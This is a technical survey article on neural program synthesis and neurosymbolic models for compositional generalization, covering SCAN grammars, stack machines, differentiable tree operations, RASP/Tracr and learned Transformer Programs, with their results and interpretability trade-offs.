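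It is unclear why the system picked this program over others that fit the same examples. It returns the first program it samples that fits, and with few examples, several programs can fit but disagree on new inputs, so the one it returns may be wrong. Nye and colleagues found that with 50 or more examples, the chance of such a failure fell below 1%. A person can also read the program and notice a suspicious rule before using it.

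### Training on millions of invented grammars

To train the network, Nye and colleagues needed many sets of examples paired with the rules behind them. They generated these from a "meta-grammar", a recipe for random rule lists. For MiniSCAN, each list had three or four rules for single words, two to four rules that combine phrases, and a final rule for joining words. If $G$ is a rule list drawn from the meta-grammar $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{X}$ is a set of examples generated from it, training maximizes

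$$\mathbb{E}_{(G,\mathcal{X})\sim\mathcal{M}}\big[\log p_\theta(G \mid \mathcal{X})\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The SCAN version trained for 48 hours on one graphics processor and saw about 9 million grammars. No relaxation is necessary, because the network learns to write the correct program as text and the interpreter plays no part in training.

The system samples and checks about 35 programs per second at test time, so a 30-second limit allows roughly 1,000 attempts. It scored 98.75% on the original MiniSCAN task, where human volunteers averaged about 84%. With only the network's single best guess and no search, it scored 37.5%. On random grammars with seven combining rules, almost twice as many as in training, it got 96.0% of new commands right, and with 13 it got 77.5%. Accuracy did not fall as outputs got longer.

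SCAN's training sets are too large for the network to process at once, so the system draws 100 examples and searches for 20 seconds. If no candidate passes, it draws another 100.

| SCAN split | Random | New verb | "Around right" | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with search (%) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Same, but only one set of 100 examples and 180 seconds (%) | 100 | 43.3 | 98.4 | 100 |
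| Accuracy without search (%) | 13.3 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average programs tried | 1,296 | 2,993 | 1,466 | 1,516 |
| Average search time (seconds) | 34 | 75 | 36 | 39 |

The resulting grammar has 14 rules, one for each SCAN word and one for joining two words. Both the network and the checking seem necessary. Accuracy was very low without checking. A program that simply enumerated rule lists, at about 1,000 per second for up to three minutes, solved nothing. A neural model trained on the same kind of random grammars to produce outputs without writing rules got less than 1% accuracy on every split.

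The third task was to convert number words into integers. Nye and colleagues added arithmetic to the rule language, so a rule could multiply the number before "hundred" by 100 and add the rest. They designed the meta-grammar around English, Spanish and Chinese. Given the basic number words and 30 other examples, the system scored 100% on English, Chinese, Japanese, Italian and Korean, 94.5% on Greek, 80.0% on Spanish, 75.5% on French and 69.5% on Vietnamese. The French score may be low because the meta-grammar assumes a base of ten, while the French word for 80 is literally "four twenties".

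### Wrong examples and missing operations

Requiring a program to fit every example works only if the examples are correct. Nye and colleagues did not test noisy data. If no program fits every example within the time limit, their system uses the one that fits the most, which could still be correct if only a few examples are wrong. Redrawing examples on SCAN would help a little. If 1% of the training pairs were wrong, a random set of 100 would have no errors about 37% of the time, but if 5% were wrong, this would fall to 0.6%.

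If the rule language lacks a necessary operation, no amount of search can find a correct program. The rule language used for MiniSCAN could not express SCAN, so Nye and colleagues had to extend it. They allowed a word to translate to nothing, as "turn" does in "turn left", and added a rule that joins the translations of two words in reverse order, since "walk left" becomes LTURN WALK. They knew SCAN's grammar when they made these changes.

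This was the main criticism in the published NeurIPS reviews of *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020). One reviewer described the meta-grammar as strong supervision that isn't available for natural data. Another pointed out that developers could keep adjusting the rule language until it solved SCAN, but that a much larger language might not work as well because more wrong programs would fit the examples by chance. The reviewers also objected to the hand-tuned selection of examples, which favoured commands containing "around" and "opposite". The meta-reviewer was also concerned that the method was too specific to SCAN.

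I think the objection is correct about the 100% scores, which show that the system can find a grammar within a space that people built to contain it. But the objection doesn't affect the transparency of the result, because the rules are equally readable however much people helped the search.

### A network that operates a stack machine

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines*, reached 100% on the same four SCAN splits without a meta-grammar. Their network operates a simple machine instead of writing rules. The machine has seven instructions, which read a word, translate the top of a stack, open or close a level of the stack, join pieces of output in one of two ways, or stop. For example, while processing "jump around right", the machine holds the items JUMP, "around" and RTURN. The network selects the instruction that joins items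 2 and 0 (counting from zero), which produces RTURN JUMP. The full output repeats this pair four times.

The training data contain no instruction sequences, so the program has to search for ones that produce the right output, starting with the shortest commands. A useless solution always exists, in which the machine reads the whole input and the network "translates" it in a single step. The record of such a run would be readable but would not show how the network arrived at the output. Chen and colleagues discouraged this by limiting each translation step to two output tokens during the search on SCAN.

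They also trained the network to group words that call for the same instructions, such as "twice" and "thrice". Without this, only two of five runs reached 100% on the length split, and the others got about 20%. The training data had not ruled out tripling "right" first in "jump around right thrice", so the failed runs could do this and produce 16 actions instead of 24.

The stack machine is more flexible than Nye's system. It learned MiniSCAN perfectly from the 14 examples, with no training on other grammars. On Lake and Baroni's "daxy" translation test, all its answers were acceptable French, although three of five runs matched the reference wording only 62.5% of the time. But much about it was still designed for such tasks, including the instructions, the order of lessons and the limits on translation steps. Chen and colleagues did not try it on ordinary translation data.

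It also explains its outputs only in part. A person can follow every instruction behind an output, but the network selects those instructions from latent representations. Chen and colleagues extracted tables of rules, such as "left" → LTURN, from the trained model, and these largely matched the true grammars. However, they used the tables to speed up training, and the network still selected the instructions at test time.

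### Language models as the proposers

A pretrained language model can propose rules without being trained on millions of invented grammars. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 MiniSCAN tasks that used random made-up words. For each task, they gave it 14 examples and asked it to write grammar rules with priorities. A parser ran the rules, and the next prompt listed the examples the rules got wrong, with the expected and actual outputs.

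| Method | Commands correct (%) | Tasks with all 10 correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers directly | 61.7 | 0 |
| One set of rules, no revision | 77.0 | 46 |
| One set of rules, up to three rounds | 98.2 | 95 |
| Five sets per round, up to three rounds | 93.3 | 85 |

The third method tries at most three programs, compared with around 1,000 for Nye's system. It did better than the fourth method. Qiu and colleagues suggest that overfitting may explain the difference, because choosing among more candidates by their score on the examples can favour rules that generalize less well. Writing rules also cost less than answering directly (4.5 cents per task for the fourth method, compared with 7.9), since the parser could reuse them for all ten commands. The prompt supplied some knowledge of the task by specifying the rule format and giving "A twice → A A" as an illustration.

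When GPT-4 had to apply its own rules instead of the parser applying them, it got about two thirds of the commands right but completed no tasks. So a rule that a language model writes may not describe how the model itself would compute the answer. The rule fully explains the output only when a separate interpreter runs it. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models probably follow their own rules better, but the distinction still applies.

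Feedback can also make rules less sensible. On a related task with lists of numbers, GPT-4 sometimes repaired a wrong rule by adding an exception for the example on which the rule had failed. It once changed "remove the value 2" to "remove the value 6 if present, otherwise remove the value 2". Because such a rule is readable, a person can notice the odd exception and suspect a mistake. On the same kind of task, when one example in eight was wrong, the share of tasks that Claude 2 solved completely fell from 36.0% to 13.2%, and the share for GPT-3.5 fell from 35.6% to 15.6%.

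Historical linguists describe how words changed over centuries with ordered rewrite rules called sound laws, such as *p* becoming *f* in the ancestor of English. In *Programming by Examples Meets Historical Linguistics*, Naik, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had language models write these laws as programs from pairs of ancestral and descendant words. Their fine-tuned model had a 6% higher pass rate than the next best open model, with a third of the parameters.

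Much recent work drops the special rule language. According to *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025), early systems mostly relied on hand-made languages to limit the number of possible programs, while newer ones have language models write in general-purpose languages such as Python. This mostly solves the problem of missing operations, but it makes choosing between programs harder, because infinitely many Python programs fit any finite set of examples.

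*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) deals with this by treating the language model as a source of prior probabilities. If $p^0(f)$ is the model's initial probability for program $f$, and the examples contain no errors, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(f \mid \mathcal{X}) \propto p^0(f) \prod_{i} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the program gets example $i$ right and 0 otherwise. The system also chooses which input to ask about next, so that the answer helps separate the remaining candidates. On CodeARC, a benchmark for inferring programs from examples, this improved accuracy for most of the language models tested, by up to 22 percentage points, and needed up to 10.5 fewer examples. The result is still a program that people can read and run, though the prior that favoured it is in a language model's weights.

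Finding the program remains difficult in general. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretrained models can replace many of the specially trained networks in systems that combine networks with programs. The main remaining problem, it argues, is inferring the symbols and the program automatically.

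### Programs in a language nobody defined

All these programs are readable because people defined what their instructions do. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026), a model instead learns its own instructions, and its programs are sequences of codes from a vocabulary of 512. One network predicts a program from the examples, and a second network executes it one code at a time. Training relaxes each choice of code into a mixture, which gradually sharpens towards a single code. At test time, the system improves the predicted program by gradient descent, typically from 1,024 starting points with 100 steps each.

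In one experiment, the model learned to shift a list to the left by one to five places and then had to shift by six to ten. Its first guesses were never right, but the search raised accuracy to 99%. These are some of the programs:

| Task | Program |
|---|---|
| Shift by 1 | 231 |
| Shift by 2 | 231 231 |
| Shift by 4 | 231 476 231 |
| Shift by 8 (not in training) | 231 231 231 231 476 476 |

Code 231 appears to shift by one place and 476 by two, but Macfarlane and colleagues could infer this only because they knew the task and could compare programs. The codes have no definition outside the second network's weights, and 231 may not do the same thing to every list or after every other code. Someone checking a learned program would therefore have to study each code much as researchers study neurons in ordinary networks. In Nye's language, by contrast, [u] [u] [u] means three copies in any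 program.

The list of codes is an approximation of what the model ran. Macfarlane and colleagues kept the weighted mixtures of codes from the search for the final run, because committing to single codes could have changed the result. The intermediate values are easier to read than the codes. After each code, the model produces probabilities over ordinary list symbols, so a person could read the partly shifted list at each step.

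Making either the programs or the intermediate values continuous instead of discrete cut accuracy on the new kinds of task from 97% to 5% or less. The learned language is limited in what it can express because its codes take no arguments and cannot branch. It has no single instruction for "shift by *k*", so shifting by eight takes six codes.

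## Networks that choose a sequence of tree operations

Chen and colleagues trained their stack machine by searching for instruction sequences that gave the right output. In *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization*, Soulos, Hu and colleagues (2023) learned such sequences with ordinary gradients. Their Differentiable Tree Machine turns one tree into another, such as a parsed sentence into a logical form, using three operations from the programming language Lisp. Car takes the left subtree, cdr takes the right subtree, and cons joins two trees under a new root. These operations were defined in advance by people, whereas Macfarlane and colleagues' model learns its numbered codes. At every step, a transformer selects an operation and the trees to apply it to.

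Training relaxes these selections into weighted mixtures, so there has to be a way to average two trees.

### Writing a tree as numbers

The machine stores trees as tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990. Such a representation treats a structure as a set of fillers (here, symbols) that occupy roles (here, positions in the tree). Each filler has a vector $f_i$, each role has a vector $r_i$, and the whole tree is

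$$T = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i.$$

The outer product $\otimes$ multiplies every number in the first vector by every number in the second, which gives a table.

Take a tree with the root NP, the left child "the" and the right child "dog". Let the fillers be NP = (1, 1), the = (1, 0) and dog = (0, 1), and let the roles be root = (1, 0, 0), left = (0, 1, 0) and right = (0, 0, 1). Then

$$T = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

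Multiplying this table by the vector for "left" returns the second column, (1, 0), which is "the".

Without the roles, the sum would not show how the tree is arranged, because the three fillers add up to (2, 2) whichever child is on the left. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) makes the same point about a network that reverses lists, since a plain sum of number vectors is the same for the lists (2, 1, 7) and (2, 7, 1).

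The role vectors can be any set of perpendicular vectors of length one. If they don't line up with the axes, the table looks like noise, but multiplying it by a role vector still returns exactly the symbol at that position. So although the machine's trees are vectors, they can be decoded with the role vectors, which ordinary latent representations lack.

### Car, cdr and cons as matrices

Car has to move the left column into the root position and clear everything else. In the example, multiplying by one fixed matrix does this:

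$$\mathrm{car}(T) = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The result is a tree with only "the" at its root. The matrix for cdr has its 1 in the third row instead, and returns "dog".

Larger trees need more entries but no new idea. If $x$ is a path from the root, such as "right, then left", and $0x$ is the same path with an extra step to the left at the start, the role matrix for car is

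$$D_0 = \sum_x r_x r_{0x}^{\top}.$$

It moves whatever is at $0x$ up to $x$ and drops the root and the right subtree. The small example uses the transpose because the roles are the columns of the table. Cons does the reverse. One matrix moves a tree down to the left, another moves a second tree down to the right, and the model adds a new symbol at the root. Joining "dog" and "the" under NP gives a table with rows (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), which represents the original tree with its children swapped.

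These matrices stay fixed during training and work the same way whatever symbols the tree contains. When Soulos and colleagues had the model learn the matrices from data instead, it got 99% of test items with unfamiliar words right, but only 35% of those with unfamiliar tree shapes, compared with 100% for the predefined matrices.

### The transformer that picks the steps

The machine starts with the input tree in its memory. At each step, a learned matrix compresses every stored tree into a short vector, and a transformer layer reads these vectors. From its outputs, the model computes three weights for the operations, a symbol to use as the new root for cons, and weights over the stored trees for each argument. If $w$ stands for the operation weights and $s$ for the new root symbol, the next tree is

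$$w_{\text{car}}\,\mathrm{car}(T_a) + w_{\text{cdr}}\,\mathrm{cdr}(T_b) + w_{\text{cons}}\big(\mathrm{cons}(T_c, T_d) + s \otimes r_{\text{root}}\big).$$

Each of $T_a$ to $T_d$ is a weighted average of the stored trees. The result of each step goes into a new memory slot, so earlier trees remain available. After a fixed number of steps, the last tree is the output. Training compares this tree with the correct one, position by position, and does not use correct sequences of operations.

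When the model mixes operations, the result is a mixture of their output trees. With 70% car and 30% cdr, the example above has (0.7, 0.3) at its root, which is neither "the" nor "dog". Soulos and colleagues found that the model mixes heavily early in training, but that the weights later settle almost entirely on one operation and one tree for each argument, although nothing in the training objective requires this.

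Mixing operations and arguments seems to be necessary for learning. When Soulos and colleagues made the model use a single operation at each step during training, accuracy was 0%. When they required a single choice only for the arguments, accuracy averaged below 10%. With mixtures for both, it was 100%.

### From a sentence to its logical form

One of the test sentences is "some crocodile washed our happy thin donkey". The input tree has S at the root, the subject on the left and the verb phrase on the right. The target has LF (logical form) at the root, the verb on the left, and on the right a node called ARGS that holds the subject and the object. Six steps are enough:

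| Step | Operation | New tree in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | car of the input | some crocodile |
| 2 | cdr of the input | washed our happy thin donkey |
| 3 | car of tree 2 | washed |
| 4 | cdr of tree 2 | our happy thin donkey |
| 5 | cons of trees 1 and 4, root ARGS | ARGS (some crocodile, our happy thin donkey) |
| 6 | cons of trees 3 and 5, root LF | LF (washed, ARGS (…)) |

A trained model has more steps available than it needs and may take another route, but its trace has this form.

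Such traces can reveal behavior that the designers did not plan. To turn a logical form into a passive sentence, the model has to add the words "was" and "by", but none of the three operations seems able to insert a word. A 28-step trace showed that the model added a word by taking the cdr of a node with only one child, which gives an empty tree, and then using cons to join two empty trees under the new word.

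### Four tasks and four baselines

Soulos and colleagues built four tasks with 10,000 training examples each. In the first, the model has to carry out one to four car and cdr operations, encoded at the root of the input tree. The second converts active sentences to logical form and back, the third does the same for passive sentences, and the fourth converts both kinds to logical form. One test set uses adjectives absent from training ("new words"). Another has three or four adjectives where training had at most two ("new shapes").

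The baselines were a standard transformer and an LSTM, both of which received the trees as bracketed strings, and two networks designed for trees.

| Task and test set (accuracy, %) | Tree machine | Transformer | LSTM | Tree2Tree LSTM | Tree Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car/cdr codes, ordinary test | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| – new words | 94 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| – new shapes | 93 | 68 | 47 | 74 | 64 |
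| Active and logical, ordinary test | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| – new words | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| – new shapes | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Passive and logical, ordinary test | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| – new words | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| – new shapes | 100 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Both to logical, ordinary test | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| – new words | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| – new shapes | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

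The transformer is slightly better at the first task when the test data resembles the training data, and far worse almost everywhere else. The tree-shaped baselines also do badly, so storing the data as a tree doesn't seem to be enough. The difference probably comes from processing trees with fixed operations.

The comparison favors the tree machine in some ways. Soulos and colleagues excluded its runs that failed to reach 90% training accuracy, and they based the number of steps on the minimum each task requires. The baselines' zeros for new words are also less surprising than they look, because the baselines had to generate adjectives they had never produced, whereas the tree machine can move a subtree without recognizing its words. None of the baselines was pretrained or had a special mechanism for copying input words.

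### Does the model generalize, or just ignore the difference?

Thomm, Hersche and colleagues (2024) reproduced these results in *Terminating Differentiable Tree Experts*, with average accuracies of 96% or more on every test set. However, they point out that the new test items need mostly the same operations as the training items, so the model can succeed by ignoring what is new about them.

This is because no step in the six-step trace depends on what is inside the noun phrases, so it makes no difference whether the donkey has two adjectives or four. The same six steps, with VP and S as the new roots, also turn the logical form back into the active sentence. A model that has learned this sequence only has to identify which kind of tree it was given, which it can do from the top of the tree.

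To test the explanation, Thomm and colleagues made a task in which the model has to reverse a whole tree by swapping the children at every branching point. Each extra adjective adds a branching point and so requires more operations. The original design got 23% of ordinary test items right and none of the items with new shapes. With 56 steps, it reached 79% on the ordinary test in a single run, but still 0% on new shapes. A lack of steps can't explain the failure on new shapes, because swapping one pair of children takes three steps (car, cdr, cons) and a tree with four adjectives has eight branching points, so 24 steps are enough.

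Ignoring irrelevant detail is still a useful kind of generalization. A grammar rule that swaps two phrases regardless of their content works the same way, and the baselines failed to learn even that. But the results give no evidence that the transformer can arrange the operations in a new order when a new input requires it.

The original design has a separate transformer layer for each step, so it grows with the number of steps. Thomm and colleagues also built a version that replaces these layers with 16 shared ones ("experts") and a network that reweights them at each step. On the 56-step task, this model had 27 million parameters instead of 47 million. It scored 100% on both the ordinary test and new words, but 0% on new shapes. Another version, which learns when to stop, nearly matched the others on the four original tasks but failed to learn tree reversal. Training was unstable for all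 the models, and Thomm and colleagues suspect the cause is that gradients fade as they pass through so many mixtures.

### Storing only the filled positions

The original representation reserves room for a symbol at every possible position, and a binary tree with depth limit $D$ has $2^{D+1}-1$ positions. A limit of 10 gives 2,047 positions, of which the crocodile sentence fills 22. A limit of 12 gives 8,191. With the 107 symbols of the passive task, each tree then takes about 876,000 numbers, and a matrix that compresses them to 64 has about 56 million weights. This matrix holds most of the original model's parameters. Memory was so limited that Soulos and colleagues trained their model on the passive task in batches of 8 examples, while the transformer baseline used batches of 256.

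In 2024, Soulos and a partly different group introduced a sparse version, which stores a tree as a coordinate list with one entry for each filled node. The crocodile sentence needs 22 entries, and raising the depth limit adds none unless a tree uses the extra depth.

The operations become bit shifts on the nodes' addresses. Suppose the root has the binary address 1. Every other address is a 1 followed by the path from the root in reverse order, with 0 for left and 1 for right. The verb phrase is then at 11, the verb at 101 and the object at 111. To take the right subtree, the program keeps the addresses below the root that end in 1 and deletes that final digit. The verb phrase moves to 1, the verb to 10 and the object to 11, which are the addresses of the root and its two children. Cons does the opposite by adding a final digit. Mixing two trees reduces the savings, because the mixture needs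 an entry for every position that either tree fills.

Thomm and colleagues used a newer version of the model from this project's code, which they report has fewer parameters and trains more stably than the original. It replaces the large compression matrix with a neural encoder. This makes the model smaller but a little harder to interpret, because the transformer's inputs no longer have a simple linear relation to the trees.

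The sparse version also accepts plain sequences, whereas the original accepts only trees. A string can be stored as a tree by putting its words on the leaves in order, so the user doesn't need a parser. However, the left subtree is then a stretch of the string that may not be a meaningful phrase, so a trace of the operations on it may be harder to follow. The original also assumes that input and output share a vocabulary, which rules out ordinary translation. The machine can insert new words with the empty-tree trick, but each one takes additional steps.

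Soulos's group argues that this kind of model is more flexible than one like Kim's grammar, in which a network only sets the parameters of a symbolic system. Each tree operation is both a symbolic step and a neural computation, so the model can fall back on mixtures where no clean rule applies. But the mixtures also make the steps harder to read.

### A readable trace from an opaque controller

When every weight is close to 0 or 1, the trace is a short program. A person can decode each intermediate tree exactly and check that each operation's effect matches its name. The trace also determines the output, as a derivation does in Kim's grammar.

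The tree machine's trace shows the operations and the intermediate trees, but not why the model chose each operation. An ordinary transformer makes each choice from vectors that compress a tree of perhaps hundreds of thousands of numbers into a few dozen. People therefore can't predict from one sentence's trace what the model will do with the next sentence. Correct traces of tree reversal, for example, would not have guaranteed that the model could handle one more adjective. Nye and colleagues' rewrite rules do not have this weakness, because no network is involved once the system has found them.

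Readable traces are still useful for criticizing the model. Because Thomm and colleagues knew exactly what the operations do and which ones each task needs, they could argue that the model ignores new adjectives. With a plain transformer, they would first have had to reconstruct the algorithm from its weights.

Mixed choices are much harder to follow. If every step blends all three operations, the output after 28 steps combines about 23 trillion sequences of operations. Each weight is visible, but no single sequence explains the result. A mixture can also be misleading even when it doesn't affect the output. If a node's two subtrees are identical, every blend of car and cdr gives the same tree, so training does not favor either one. A simple check is to replace each mixture with its largest component and see whether the output stays the same.

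Silva (2026), in *A Symbolic Neural CPU for Quantization-Simulated Writeback and Interpretable Program Execution*, included this check in evaluating a related model, which executes programs for a simulated processor. At each instruction, the model selects one of eight named operations and writes the result to a numbered register. Training uses mixtures, and testing uses only the top choice. The main model reproduced the reference machine exactly, and a version that rounds its results to eight bits still selected the right operations in programs of 1,000 instructions.

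Unlike Soulos and colleagues, Silva had to train the choice of operation with the correct operation as a label, because the model did not produce a readable path without these labels. The two may differ because blends of arithmetic operations can approximate each other's results, while a blend of two different trees is rarely a valid tree. The task of Silva's controller is also easier than that of the tree machine's, because its input includes the name of the operation. On tasks that hid the name, the controller was limited in how well it used information from earlier steps.

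Other researchers are trying to address the small number of operations. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* (2025) implements a complete Lisp in vectors, which can in principle express any computation. *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!* (2025) adds arithmetic, with the goal of training networks whose internal states people can read as programs. Such systems often use compressed, fixed-size vectors, which avoid the growth in the tree machine's tables but introduce errors. They therefore need a "cleanup memory" that replaces a noisy vector with the nearest known one, and their behaviour depends heavily on how this memory is set up.

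### Tree-like structure in ordinary networks

Vectors in standard networks may already have this filler-and-role structure. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this by trying to replace a network's encoder with the formula $W(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i) + b$, where $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the input's fillers and roles, and $W$ and $b$ stretch, rotate and shift the result to match the network's own vectors. They fitted the formula to the encoder's vectors and then fed its output to the network's original decoder. If the decoder still gives the right answer, the formula has captured the information the decoder uses.

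In one experiment, ten recurrent networks learned to reverse lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the decoder gave the right answer at least 99.98% of the time for all ten networks. Counting only from the left worked poorly. Across four kinds of network and three tasks, average accuracy with the two-ended roles was at least 97.3%. McCoy and colleagues also found this structure in seven language models, including GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma-3-27b.

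They could also edit the vectors. In a language model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject's role to the object's. The model then behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This is good evidence that the formula is faithful.

The same method could, in principle, make the tree machine's controller less opaque. In the original version, the vectors that enter the transformer already have this form, since a matrix computes them from a tree. But McCoy and colleagues' formula describes what a vector contains, not how it was computed or how the network uses it next. The researcher also has to guess the right roles in advance, and a good fit doesn't prove that the network uses all of them. For example, roles that give each item's position from both ends would also fit a network that counts only from the left.

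## Transformers that can be converted into programs

RASP, a small programming language, can express the steps that McCoy and colleagues' formula leaves out. Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav designed it in 2021 so that each of its operations corresponds to a part of a transformer. Translating a RASP program into transformer weights is fairly straightforward, but recovering a program from trained weights is much harder. Researchers have tried this with both specially restricted transformers and ordinary ones.

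### RASP and the Tracr compiler

A RASP program works on whole sequences. For the input "hello", the built-in variable `tokens` holds the five letters and `indices` holds the numbers 0 to 4. The language has three main operations:

- **Element-wise operations** change each position separately. Multiplying `indices` by 3 gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. In a transformer, an MLP does this.
- **Select** compares positions with each other and marks the pairs that meet a condition. The table of marks corresponds to an attention pattern.
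- **Aggregate** collects the values at the marked positions and averages them, as an attention head does.

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, give an example with three positions, whose indices are 0, 1 and 2. For each of the numbers 1, 0 and 2, select marks the positions with a smaller index:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Aggregating the values 10, 20 and 30 with this table gives 10, 0 and 15. The 15 is the average of 10 and 20, because the last row marks the first two positions.

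Their program for sorting distinct numbers has four lines. With the input 7 2 5, and positions counted from 1, it works like this:

| Line | Operation | Result for 7 2 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Select, for each number, all numbers that are no larger | 7 marks all three, 2 marks itself, 5 marks 2 and 5 |
| 2 | Count the marks | 3, 1, 2 |
| 3 | Select, for each position, the number whose count equals that position | Position 1 marks 2, position 2 marks 5, position 3 marks 7 |
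| 4 | Aggregate the marked numbers | 2 5 7 |

Tracr is a compiler that turns such programs into transformers. It works out which values each variable can take, uses a hand-made library to build an attention or MLP block for each operation, and arranges the blocks in layers. Every variable gets its own dimensions of the residual stream. For example, a program that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x" needs 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one for each of its two variables.

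Researchers know in advance which algorithm a compiled transformer runs, so they can check whether an interpretability tool recovers it. But the transformer learns nothing from data, and someone has to write the program first. Compiled models also use more dimensions than they need. When Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress them into fewer dimensions, the models dropped unnecessary features and stored the less important ones in superposition.

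### A transformer restricted to named variables

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, kept Tracr's layout but used gradient descent to learn the program. They restricted their models, called Transformer Programs, to guarantee that each can be translated exactly into Python after training.

The residual stream of such a model is a list of named variables. It starts with two, the token and its position. A variable with $k$ possible values takes up $k$ coordinates, of which one is 1 and the rest are 0. Each head writes a new variable into new coordinates, whereas a head in an ordinary transformer adds its output to the numbers already in the stream. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads, the stream ends up with $(2 + LH)k$ coordinates, and each one has a stated meaning, such as "the token is b".

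Each head reads exactly one variable for each of its three roles. It compares a query variable at the current position with a key variable at other positions, and copies a value variable from the position it selects. A matching rule lists, for every value of the query, the one key value that matches it. In matrix form, the matches are

$$S = (xW_Q)\,W_{\text{rule}}\,(xW_K)^{\top},$$

where $x$ is the residual stream, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ pick out the query and key variables, and $W_{\text{rule}}$ is a table of zeros and ones with a single 1 in each row. The entry $S_{ij}$ is 1 if position $j$ matches position $i$.

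The head uses hard attention, which copies from a single position, because ordinary attention would average over all matches, and the average of "b" and "c" isn't a letter. It copies from the nearest match, or from the first token of the sequence if nothing matches.

Requiring a single match per row keeps the code short but makes some rules awkward to express. "Less than", which human-written RASP programs use for sorting, needs several matches for one query value. In preliminary experiments, Friedman and colleagues allowed several matches and got similar accuracy, but the programs were harder to understand.

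The model also has numerical heads, which count matches instead of copying a value, and MLPs, which each read two variables and write one. The program can represent each MLP in full as a lookup table, which has 256 entries if both input variables have 16 values. Finally, a linear classifier computes a score for each possible output by adding up contributions from the values of all the variables. Its weights are real numbers, so this part of the program is a table of numbers rather than a set of rules.

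### Two heads and a repeated letter

One small model has two layers with one head each and no MLPs. Its input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter. The model should output the number that followed that letter earlier in the input, or "unknown" if the letter has not occurred before. For "a1b2b2a", the correct output is 1.

In the trained program, head 1 copies the token from the previous position. Head 2 uses the current token as its query and head 1's output as its key. One of head 2's rules in Python is `if token in {"a"}: return attn_1_output == "a"`, which matches an "a" to positions right after an "a".

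| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| Output of head 1 | start | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

The token at position 7 is "a". Only position 2 has "a" in the bottom row, so head 2 copies that position's token, 1. If the last letter were "b", positions 4 and 6 would both match, and the head would copy from position 6 because it is nearer. If the last letter were "c", no position would match, and the head would copy the start marker, which the classifier can turn into "unknown".

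The program made no mistakes on the test set. Researchers had already found this pair of heads, known as an induction head, by analysing the weights of ordinary transformers, but here anyone can read it in the code. Like Nye and colleagues' rules, the code is faithful by construction, because it computes the same function as the model.

Unlike the test score, the code shows that head 1 copies the start marker instead of the previous token at position 9, the last position the model can handle. This doesn't affect head 2, because no later position can attend to position 9.

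### Gumbel-Softmax and the cost of sharp choices

To train discrete choices, such as which variable a head reads, Friedman and colleagues used a relaxation called Gumbel-Softmax. Each option $i$ has a learned score $z_i$. At every training step, the program adds a random number $g_i$ (drawn from a Gumbel distribution) and gives the option the weight

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((z_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((z_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

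The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. Without the noise, two options with scores of 1 and 0.5 get weights of 54% and 46% at a temperature of 3, but more than 99% and less than 1% at 0.1. Training lowers the temperature from 3 to 0.01, so the mixtures gradually turn into single choices. The noise makes the model try different options. In this example, the lower-scoring option gets the larger weight about 38% of the time. When training ends, the model keeps the option with the highest score.

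*What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) tests whether accuracy survives this change by separately evaluating the soft model (with mixtures), the hard model (with single choices) and the extracted Python code. For the addition of one- and two-digit numbers, a soft model partway through training got 90.50% of answers entirely right, while the Python program from the same checkpoint got 14.16%. The scoring rules differed slightly, but the Python code's rule covered fewer positions and so should have been easier to satisfy. Further training didn't solve the problem, as the run ended at 56.12%. In another task, all five runs exceeded 99.89% as soft models, but only one final program was still at 100%, and the worst was at 32.0%.

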